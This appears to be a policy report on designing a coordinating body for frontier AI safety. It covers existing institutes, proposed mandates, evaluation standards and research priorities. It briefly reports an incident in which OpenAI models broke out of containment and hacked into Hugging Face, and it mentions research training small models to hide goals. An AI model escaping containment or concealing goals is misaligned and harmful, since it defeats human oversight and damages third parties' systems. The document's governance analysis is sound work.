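# A coordinating body for frontier AI safety: its research, evaluations, mandate and governance

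## What there is to coordinate, and which bodies do it now

A coordinating body for frontier AI safety aligns the work of the companies, government institutes and independent researchers who study the dangers of the most capable AI systems. It need not have power over any of them. This work is now spread over very different kinds of organisations, most of them founded since 2023, and more are planned. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with its rivals Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Its reported name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan, 2026).

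Whether the field needs another organisation depends on what the present ones fail to do, and on why they fail.

### Four terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The model behind the newest paid version of a chatbot, which can draft a contract and repair a computer program, is a frontier model when it is released but may not be one two years later. A bank's fraud filter is not a frontier model, however good it is, because it does only one job. Each proposal defines the frontier differently. The Frontier Act, a bill two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, sorts companies into frontier developers, large frontier developers and very large ones, with heavier duties for each category, according to *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, an issue of the Transformer newsletter from that month.

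*Safety science* is research into how AI systems cause harm, how to measure the risk and how to reduce it. Fire-safety laboratories do similar work when they burn sofas to learn how fast smoke fills a room and test which alarms wake a sleeping child. For AI, the questions include how much a model can help with a cyberattack and how people could keep control of a system whose aims differ somewhat from theirs.

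An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, compares evaluations to crash tests. The American road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards. Many people already test AI models, but less work goes into analysing the results, sharing them with the public and setting standards.

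*Open research* is research whose methods and results, and where possible data and code, anyone can read, check and reuse. One example is Inspect, a toolkit for running evaluations that the British government's AI Security Institute gives away. Open research does not require open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company can publish a good test without releasing its model's parameters.

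### Why separate efforts fall short

The first thing to coordinate is who pays for research. Suppose a finding would cost $10 million to produce and would be worth $3 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $15 million, so the work is worth doing. But no company will do it alone, because it would spend $10 million to gain $3 million while its rivals benefited for free. In general, if each of *n* companies gains *b* from a finding that costs *c*, a company acting alone pays only if *b* is greater than *c*, though the group is better off whenever *nb* is greater than *c*. When *c* is between *b* and *nb*, the work is worth doing but no company does it. Economists call such findings public goods.

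The figures are invented, and the argument is a deduction from incentives that gives no estimate of the size of the shortfall. Other incentives reduce it. Safety work that makes a product more reliable pays for itself, and a company may give a method away because an accident at a rival would lead to tighter regulation of every company. The shortfall should be largest for work with no commercial use, such as measuring how much a model could help someone make a pathogen.

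Duplication is a separate problem, because testers who evaluate the same model can get results that are hard to compare. Designing an evaluation involves choices that no theory settles. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists several: how much testing is enough, how much of the method to disclose, and whether to measure absolute risk or marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. If one tester gives a model ten attempts and a web browser, and another gives it one attempt and no tools, the first might report a success rate of 60 per cent and the second 20 per cent. The difference would mostly reflect the testers' choices, so a reader would learn little about the model.

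Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) argued in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that government testers would duplicate less work if they shared results, and that common procedures would make it easier for a company to work with evaluators in several countries. That seems right, though some duplication is useful replication, because two independent tests that agree are stronger evidence than one. Duplication is wasteful when testers build similar tests separately and still can't compare the results.

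Some of the evidence is held inside companies, in unreleased models, training records and logs of internal use. Transformer reported that the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI models broke out of containment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in OpenAI's internal evaluations. Outsiders need a company's permission to see this kind of evidence, and they can lose that access if they share what they learn. Adan and colleagues pointed out that companies might be less willing to let a government institute test their models if they knew that the results would go to other institutes. Governments also have reasons to withhold evidence, since a finding about cyberattacks may touch on national security. A body whose purpose is to spread evidence may therefore receive less of it.

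Finally, competition penalises laboratories that wait. A laboratory that pauses for safety checks may lose customers to its rivals, but it loses fewer if they pause too. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from late 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". It added that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. OpenAI gave no figure for its loss, and a company that has paused has every reason to want its rivals held to the same rule. But its complaint about not knowing is believable, and a coordinating body could help in a modest way by supplying reliable information about what other laboratories are doing. The pause also shows that a company can bear the penalty, at least sometimes.

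These problems do not all have the same remedy. Pooled funding and a common test protocol would do much to fix underfunded research and incomparable results. Getting access to the evidence inside companies, or making it safe for a developer to wait, is much harder because it requires the companies to give something up.

### The bodies that exist

**The Frontier Model Forum** is the companies' own organisation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023 as an industry non-profit, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its first executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, according to The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole*. The Forum describes its mission as identifying best practices, supporting research and helping information move between those who need it. By mid-2024 it had working groups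 on biology, cyberattacks, the security of the models themselves, how to evaluate models, and how to write a company safety framework, which sets out the precautions a developer will take at each level of capability. The Forum has continued to share information, and NIST's slides for a government workshop in May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), include a separate part on that work.

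That mission doesn't let the Forum order a member to do anything. It produces briefs and shared understandings, and a member that dislikes a practice can ignore it. All its members signed the safety commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit, which required them to publish safety frameworks, but they made those promises at an intergovernmental meeting and the Forum cannot enforce them. The Forum also cannot pay for much. The AI Safety Fund, which it helped set up with several philanthropies, began with a little over $10 million for independent researchers worldwide. An outside administrator, Meridian Prime, ran the first round of proposals, which was a sensible way to keep the companies from choosing their own examiners.

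**The UK AI Security Institute** is the best equipped of the public bodies. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it remains a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with no separate legal existence. The institute puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100, with priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. It tests leading models before release. In a job advertisement of August 2026, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), it calls itself the world's largest and best-funded team working on advanced AI risks. The advertisement is not a neutral source, but the institute's budget makes the claim plausible. Its directors at the end of November were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy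 Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

Even this institute relies on developers' consent and has no power to demand their models. When the Prime Minister raised the alarm about self-improving AI around the start of December 2026, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's expertise for independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. If the institute publishes something a developer considers confidential, it risks not being invited back. Its research grants come to a little over £15 million, which is more than the Forum's fund but still modest for a field that includes cyber misuse, safeguards, control and the influence of AI on human opinion. The autumn Budget provided a further £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals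 and councils, but 10 Downing Street did not state the institute's share.

**The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)** began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Most of the leading developers are in the US, but the center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News.

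Its leadership has also been unsteady. The government hired one director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, CNA carried a report of a plan to move three senior officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). By 8 November the centre still had no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report there informally. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the President could bring it prominence and money, a reasonable hope for a centre with $10 million a year.

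The centre's formal powers are slight. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to reach voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards. It is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which is an unusual duty for a safety tester. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records the first agreements, made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST describes the testing under these agreements as voluntary.

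The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Transformer quoted in July, disputes that description of the wider American system. He thinks the administration already runs "a de facto licensing regime for frontier AI". If he is right, companies may feel less free to refuse a test than they are on paper. But such informal pressure depends on who holds office, and it gives the centre no right to a model. The Frontier Act would let the Commerce Secretary, rather than the centre, suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

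The centre's weakness shows most in what it publishes. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. NIST lists guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation that the centre issued under its newest name, so the Associated Press went a little too far in writing that the centre had stopped publishing its research. It seems to have stopped publishing findings about particular models. Two of its public assessments from earlier in the year covered DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both Chinese open-weight models that it could download without anybody's permission.

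**The International Network** joins government institutes of this kind. Governments agreed to create it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Just before that meeting, Adan and colleagues found that it had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and they thought it was better regarded as a gathering of entities than as a single entity. It had no secretariat or joint fund, so they proposed creating both. According to NIST, it has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science and has published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement. This work is useful, but a forum of governments that mostly rely on voluntary access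 themselves cannot compel a company to grant access. Its members may not even be free to share their findings with one another.

**Independent evaluators** operate outside both industry and government. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that began as the evaluations team of another charity, the Alignment Research Center, and separated from it in December 2023. It is funded largely by donations and is known for measuring the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. An organisation like METR can choose its questions without approval from a minister or a member company. However, it has no legal power over developers, so it can test unreleased models only when a company allows it, and a confidentiality agreement can give that company a say in what it publishes. It cannot bind anyone to its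 conclusions, and because it must raise its own budget, it cannot fund the wider field. The Frontier Act would strengthen the position of outside evaluators by requiring the very largest developers to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

### The gap, and a reason to doubt that a new body would fill it

Frontier AI safety lacks an organisation that runs the same tests on every leading developer's models under terms known in advance, publishes at least an outline of the results, and can afford research that no single company will fund. Organisations in London, Maryland and Berkeley do parts of this work, but nobody has the authority or the funds to combine these efforts.

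A coordinating body might add little, because the same companies already face much the same requests under many other arrangements. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, ABC News reported. Ten companies and six governments then accepted some independent testing and early warnings under the Paris call for AI safety and security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the call, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. On 4 December King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace before executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. The principles have industry backing and are not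 intended to shape regulation, The National reported in *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Unlike a pledge, a new body would have staff to write the common test, run it and keep the records. That is a good argument for a body that takes on a definite job of this kind. It is a weak one for a body that would convene meetings and issue principles, because the Forum and the International Network already do that. Having staff also wouldn't give the new body access to models. If it still had to ask each company for them, it would be in the position the UK institute is in today, probably with less money and fewer people.

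## Which functions the mandate should include

The founders of a new coordinating body would have to write a mandate setting out what it must do and what it may not do. Since 2023, planners have proposed eight main functions for bodies of this kind, ranging from summarising other people's research to building frontier models. Some cost little and require almost nothing from AI companies, while others would cost billions or take decisions away from companies. A few cause harm when one organisation performs them together.

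### From reports to permits

**Assessing evidence.** The body would review published studies, test results and companies' safety documents, and report regularly on what researchers know, how sure they are and where they disagree. Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Schmidt and colleagues proposed an International Panel on AI Safety for this purpose in October 2023, modelled on the UN's climate panel. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) gives a similar job to a Commission on Frontier AI, one of four institutions it sketches.

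Such a panel costs little and threatens nobody, but it depends on what others choose to release. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without asking an oil company, whereas much of the evidence on frontier models is held by their developers. If the panel takes a year to produce a report, the companies will have replaced the models it describes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio already leads an International AI Safety Report that does much of this work, so a new body would need another reason to exist.

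The body could **do or fund research**, using money, computing time and access to models to produce methods, data and findings. Ho and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project that would bring leading researchers and engineers together and give them a great deal of computing power, but they noted that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. Grants to outside researchers avoid some of that problem and reach people who would never move to a central laboratory. But a body that only funds research may have no staff who can tell a good test from a bad one, so it should do some research itself if it also plans to evaluate models.

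**Evaluating models** requires a model, a test protocol and enough computing time, and it produces a measured result with a statement of how far to trust it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2023) wanted an international consortium of developers and outside evaluators to organise this. They thought the evaluators of the time were too alike, effort went to the wrong places and the incentives were perverse. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the Paris call of November 2026 added a useful output, a public directory of non-sensitive results. An evaluation does not prevent the developer from releasing the model, whatever the result.

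**Writing standards** means turning research and testing experience into rules that different people could independently apply in the same way. A testing standard would fix choices such as the number of attempts and the tools a model gets, so readers could compare results from different testers. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, asked for minimum testing standards similar to those in accounting and finance, as The Straits Times reported in *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*.

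The danger is in writing rules too early. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled that in 2023 and 2024 his company feared that AI laws written ahead of the evidence could create pointless work while missing the most important sources of risk. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. That is more plausible for cyberattacks, where there is plenty to measure, than for loss of control, where researchers still disagree about what a test would show.

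**Accrediting auditors** would involve reviewing each applicant's methods, staff and financial ties, then granting a licence that the body could later withdraw. Demand for auditors is outpacing licensing. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced on 3 December that the companies that signed its voluntary accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. That left four weeks to find one, with no settled test of who is competent.

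*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives accredited private auditors a larger role. They would check whether developers follow their safety frameworks, carry out examinations that the government orders, and report their findings to the people who write the next round of standards. The government would keep final authority and would go through the courts to halt a model's development or use.

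**Approving releases.** A body with this function compares a model's evaluation with a standard, then permits, delays or bans its release. Anthropic asked Congress for this in June 2026. Its proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations of a training run. The developer would also need more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). Amodei used the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, as his template. Qualified outsiders would have to test each model for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse a release on those four grounds only, with protections against political favouritism. He left open whether an agency or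 authorised private organisations would run the tests.

In July, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, proposed a milder option, a standards body with US government backing. It would be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, which is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he compared it to FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers. Its 30-day review of models would start as voluntary and could become mandatory.

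A time limit on reviews protects companies from indefinite delay, but it can also make the review meaningless. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this criticism of a framework that requires the US government's testing centre to evaluate models before release. Under that framework, the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only to the extent that the centre had enough staff to keep up. Suppose a proper test takes one team 30 days and the body has two teams. If four developers submit models in the same week, two of those models can be released untested without breaking any rule. These numbers are invented, but frontier companies tend to release models close together, so such a backlog is plausible.

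### Coordinating a slowdown

To coordinate a slowdown, a body would need evidence of risk and reliable information on what each developer is training, and it would produce an agreed limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out five principles for legislation, two of which concern speed. One would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor, which is meant to keep people involved when AI systems improve AI systems. The other would let regulators block the training or use of models above certain capability levels unless they have safeguards to match, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

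OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called instead for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. Such limits would cap capability, whereas a waiting period limits the pace of development. A body told to "coordinate a slowdown" would have to make a political choice between the two.

The argument for giving a body this function starts from the disadvantage of stopping first. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both wait and 1 if neither does, and a company that waits while its rival carries on scores 0. If a company that carries on alone scores 2, each company prefers to wait as long as the other does. Trustworthy news that its rival has stopped is then enough to make a company wait, and a coordinating body with no powers can help. If a company that carries on alone scores 4, each company does better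 by carrying on whatever its rival does. Only a penalty of more than 1 for carrying on will change that, so a body with no powers is useless.

Nobody knows which situation the laboratories are in, and it may change with each new model. Some evidence suggests that they can tolerate waiting. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January for its next flagship model. It also imposed a 14-day wait on itself between training each new model and using it to research the next one's capabilities, La Nación reported. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10 per cent that day, according to The Business Times, but they were recovering from a slide the week before, so the rise is weak evidence of what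 investors thought of the delay. Anthropic also chose how long to wait, which is much easier than accepting a length set by someone else.

Coordinated limits on the pace of AI development face objections from opposite sides. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely but asked who should set the pace, pointing out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public. A slowdown agreed among the leaders can protect their lead, even if they are sincere about the danger, and competition law may forbid rivals to agree on how fast they develop their products. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination altogether and wants each company to answer for its own products. If a company as large as Meta is left out of a limit, the others have a reason to break it.

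Others think a slowdown is not enough. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that careful developers can build it safely. A research body has no special knowledge that would settle this dispute, because it depends on how much risk people will accept and how far they trust foreign governments.

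The body could have a smaller role, verifying a slowdown without having the power to call one. If governments or companies agree on a waiting period, someone has to check that they keep it, and this takes much the same skills as evaluation.

### Building frontier models: the "CERN for AI"

CERN is the laboratory near Geneva where European governments pooled their money to build particle accelerators that none could easily afford alone. People who want a "CERN for AI" have at least two institutions in mind. One is a shared laboratory for safety research, which is close to Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project. The other would train its own frontier models so that public researchers could study them and more countries could use them. Ho and colleagues gave the goal of wider access to advanced systems to a separate institution, the Frontier AI Collaborative.

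The best argument for a laboratory that builds its own frontier models is that it would solve the access problem completely. Its researchers could inspect the training data, repeat a training run with one thing changed, and publish without a company's permission. No evaluator who visits a developer can do all of that.

However, a laboratory can only study the frontier this way if it keeps up with it. It would need to hire the best engineers, spend a very large share of its budget on chips, and find new ways to make models more capable. Those methods would then spread through publication, staff moving to other jobs, or theft. Companies would also see the laboratory as another competitor close behind them. If the leaders are already only a few months apart, that gives each of them one more reason to hurry. CERN didn't have this problem because no company was racing it to build a bigger accelerator.

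A public laboratory would answer this objection if governments closed the private frontier programmes and moved the work there, because it would then replace the race. But governments would have to take over some of the most valuable companies in the world, or at least their main product, and no current plan for a coordinating body proposes anything close to that. A laboratory added alongside the companies would have the drawbacks of the idea without replacing the race.

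The body could do a good deal of its safety research at lower cost on small models, because this research needs a model with a particular flaw more than it needs the most capable model. For example, researchers can train a small model to hide a goal and then see which tests find it. The result may not hold for a much larger model, so some research would still need frontier models, which the body would have to borrow from companies.

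### The proposals side by side

Few of the planners decided who would pay, so several entries in the funder column are inferred from the kind of body each planner had in mind.

| Proposal | Functions | Likely funder | Overseer | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI (Ho and colleagues, 2023) | Assesses evidence | Governments | Member governments | None |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization (Ho and colleagues, 2023) | Writes standards, helps countries apply them, might monitor compliance | Governments | Member governments | Depends on a future agreement |
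| Frontier AI Collaborative (Ho and colleagues, 2023) | Widens access to advanced AI | Governments and companies | Public and private partners | None |
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues, 2023) | Does safety research | Governments and companies | Undecided | None |
| Evaluation consortium (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2023) | Coordinates evaluations and the response to their results | Still to be found | Developers and outside evaluators | Rests on members' consent |
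| International Panel on AI Safety (Suleyman, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) | Assesses evidence | Undecided | Independent experts | None |
| Hassabis's standards body (July 2026) | Writes standards, reviews models | Industry, if it follows FINRA | US government | Voluntary 30-day review that could become mandatory |
| Amodei's regulator (June 2026, widened in November) | Tests models, approves releases, limits speed | Undecided | US government | Could block releases and, in the later version, training |
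| ARI's blueprint (August 2026) | Writes standards, accredits verifiers | Undecided | US government | Court action to halt development or use |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (reported September 2026) | Writes standards, accredits auditors, supports outside testing | Founding companies | No government overseer | Not set out |

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is the proposal closest to existing, but so little about it is public that it is safest to treat it as a plan. OpenAI confirmed in September that the work was under way, but nearly every other detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to one publication. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, though Stan noted that her own outlet had not verified the story. A launch was still unconfirmed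 in early December. Late in the year, OpenAI complained that it could not tell whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards, which suggests that SAFA had not begun to supply that information.

Stan reports that the companies wanted federal oversight until a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, adds that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new oversight, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

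According to this account, SAFA plans to support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify auditors, and spell out what companies must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made. The last task may be the most valuable, because a promise to "test for dangerous capabilities" commits a company to very little until someone specifies the test. The list does not include research, which companies acting alone tend to underfund.

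The planners had not yet decided who would belong to SAFA or whether it should test models itself, though some of them doubted that the US government's centre had the resources for increasingly complex tests. 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but might come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the criteria for deciding which models need assessment, so the founding companies would in effect help decide which of their competitors had to be assessed. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another body would solve much, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions to respond to public worry.

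### Which functions belong together

Research, evaluation and assessment complement one another. People who run tests learn which ones break, which shows researchers what to work on, and researchers supply better tests. Both groups know which published claims to believe, and that is most of the skill in writing an assessment. Separating the three functions would mean hiring the same scarce specialists for each.

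It is harder to decide whether the mandate should include setting standards. Writing a good testing standard requires experience of testing, so evaluators should have a large say in it. But suppose the same body writes the standard and runs the tests, and its standard treats a model as low-risk if it completes fewer than 5 per cent of a set of laboratory-planning tasks. If a university group later shows that models scoring 3 per cent can still help a novice a great deal, the body has to admit that the standard was wrong and re-examine every model it cleared. It will be tempted to find fault with the study instead. Paying outsiders to try to break its tests can reduce that temptation, but it is simpler to let a different organisation decide what counts as a pass.

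ARI's division of work has its own weakness, because its private verifiers would contribute to the standards they are later paid to check. Their knowledge is the reason to consult them, but they would earn more from standards that take longer to check.

Accreditation conflicts with almost every other function. If SAFA tested models and also certified auditors, it would be licensing its own competitors. A body that funds research would soon face a similar conflict, because the groups able to design a good evaluation are often the ones able to carry it out. After spending three years and several million dollars on a group's method, the funder would have to decide whether that group was fit to use it, and refusing would look like admitting that the money was wasted. The group would also be reluctant to criticise its funder.

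These overlaps are hard to avoid in such a small field. 李's list of candidates for scientific adviser to SAFA includes Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, though some of the people on it had not been formally approached. Barnes founded and runs the evaluator METR, while Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US government's testing centre. Both would know the subject far better than most, but if Barnes took the post and kept her current job, she would be advising an organisation that might certify her own.

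The power to approve releases changes how developers and evaluators behave during a test. A developer has good reason to tell a research institute about an odd result, because the institute may help explain it. If the institute can also block a product worth billions, the developer's lawyers will want to review any disclosure first. Evaluators who may have to defend every judgement in court will prefer tests that are easy to defend over tests that are informative. American aviation deals with this by dividing the work between the FAA, which certifies aircraft, and the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations it cannot enforce. Amodei's analogy uses only the FAA, but the safety board is a better model for a scientific body.

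### Whether science without power changes anything

A narrow scientific mandate is practical because companies and governments might agree to it. The body would ask developers for access and candour but leave them in charge of their products. People who disagree about regulation could also use the same measurements. Casar and Zuckerberg will not agree on what to do about a dangerous model, but both could in principle accept the same figure for how often it completes a cyberattack. They would be much less likely to accept it if the body that produced it also campaigned for a pause.

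The objection is that measurements alone may change nothing. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major laboratories already test their models before release and use outside testers, but that a bad result does not necessarily have consequences. He also argues that published risk assessments are only as good as a company's willingness to honour their purpose. By his account, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another that it treats as the real one. If he is right, a body that collects its members' documents will receive ones prepared for it, which may not be the ones they follow.

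In September, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for binding government oversight of frontier models in place of corporate self-regulation, The Straits Times reported. Dario Amodei, who runs the frontier AI company Anthropic, has also written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

The claim that science without power changes nothing is too strong, though I would not call the whole case wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work in 2026 even though no law required it. Customers, insurers and legislators can also act on published results, and a law that blocks dangerous releases is unworkable until someone can measure which releases are dangerous. But all of this influence depends on other people choosing to respond. A company that is close to running out of money, or whose leaders think the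 danger is imaginary, can read a bad result and release the model anyway.

So the power has to exist somewhere, but for the reasons above it probably should not sit with the scientists. Unlike a research institute, a government can answer to courts and voters for a decision to ban a product. But the US federal government does not yet have such a power, and federal legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, though the White House might not welcome it, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A mandate written now should therefore be useful without a law and not need rewriting if one passes.

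### A model mandate

The following paragraph is an illustration of what such a mandate could look like.

> The body shall assess the evidence on severe risks from frontier AI models. It shall fund research into measuring and reducing those risks, and do this research itself where that improves its evaluations. It shall run the same set of evaluations on every participating developer's models and publish its methods and at least a summary of each result. It shall offer test protocols to the organisations that write standards, verify on request whether developers are keeping to limits set by others, and report its findings to any authority with legal power over a model. It shall not set binding standards, accredit auditors, approve or forbid a release, negotiate limits on AI development, or train a model more capable than those already publicly released.

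The mandate includes assessment because it costs little once the body employs people who run tests, although assessment alone would not justify a new organisation. It includes research because companies acting alone will underfund it, and doing some of it in-house keeps the body's evaluators competent. The common evaluations are the centre of the mandate because they fill the gap that existing organisations leave. They cover only "participating" developers because a body without legal power cannot test a developer that refuses.

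The mandate should include proposing standards but not setting them. The body may offer a protocol, but SAFA, a government agency or another organisation decides whether to adopt it and what counts as a pass, so the body is free to say later that its own test was poor. The mandate should exclude accreditation because the body would fund some of the auditors and compete with others. It should also exclude approval, which belongs to a public authority and would make developers more guarded during tests. The body should not negotiate a slowdown, because that is a political decision with legal hazards for the companies, but it may verify one, because verification is measurement. The ban on training more capable models keeps the body out of the race to build them, and still allows it to train the small, deliberately flawed models that researchers need.

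Some requests are easy to answer under this text. If a developer asks for a letter stating that its new model is safe, the body refuses and points to the published result. If Congress enacts a 60-day waiting period and asks whether five companies have complied, the body can check, but it should not advise Congress to change the period to 90 days.

The case is harder when a result shows, three days before a planned release, that the model can carry out a serious cyberattack with little human help. The body immediately tells the developer and any authority with legal power over the model. An authority with that power can stop the release. If there is none, the developer decides whether to go ahead, and the body can only publish a summary that leaves out whatever would help an attacker.

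## Choosing and funding the shared research

A coordinating body with a mandate to fund safety research won't have enough money for every applicant, so it needs an agenda for deciding which research to fund. Its staff would collect open problems from researchers, companies and governments, and group them so that the same problem isn't listed under several names. They would then judge how important and how neglected each problem is, which requires finding out who is already working on it. They would commission the work nobody else is doing, review the results, and revise the agenda.

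Collecting and grouping are the easy part, because nobody's favourite topic has to lose.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to work on a shared agenda for AI safety research. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) published it in May as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, from government institutes in Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They gave their own views, not necessarily those of their employers.

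A planning committee of eight scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, prepared the first draft. They based it on the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen earlier lists of priorities, some by AI companies. Participants commented in writing and in person over several rounds, and the final version includes only points of broad agreement. It covers technical research and leaves out policy.

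Song and colleagues sort this research into three areas. *Risk assessment* is the study of how severe and likely a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities and work on measurement, which they consider imprecise and hard to repeat. *Development* means stating exactly what a system should do, designing it to do that, and checking that it does. *Control* covers monitoring systems in use, intervening when they misbehave, and making society better able to cope with failures.

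They did not rank the topics, so a funder with $10 million cannot learn from the document whether to spend it on better measurement or better monitoring. This is probably because a hundred people edited the list by consensus, and each had a reason to keep their own topic but little reason to remove anyone else's. To rank the topics, they would also have had to agree on the size of each risk, and Song and colleagues report that expert opinion on loss of control ranges from implausible to likely.

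A coordinating body should therefore start from the Singapore list, have a small panel rank it and publish its reasons, and set a date for revising the ranking. In May 2025, Song and colleagues wrote that AI systems were not yet capable enough for a loss of control. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked into Hugging Face. A panel would want to review its ranking after such an incident, even though it was not the permanent loss of control that Song and colleagues had in mind.

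### The work companies leave undone

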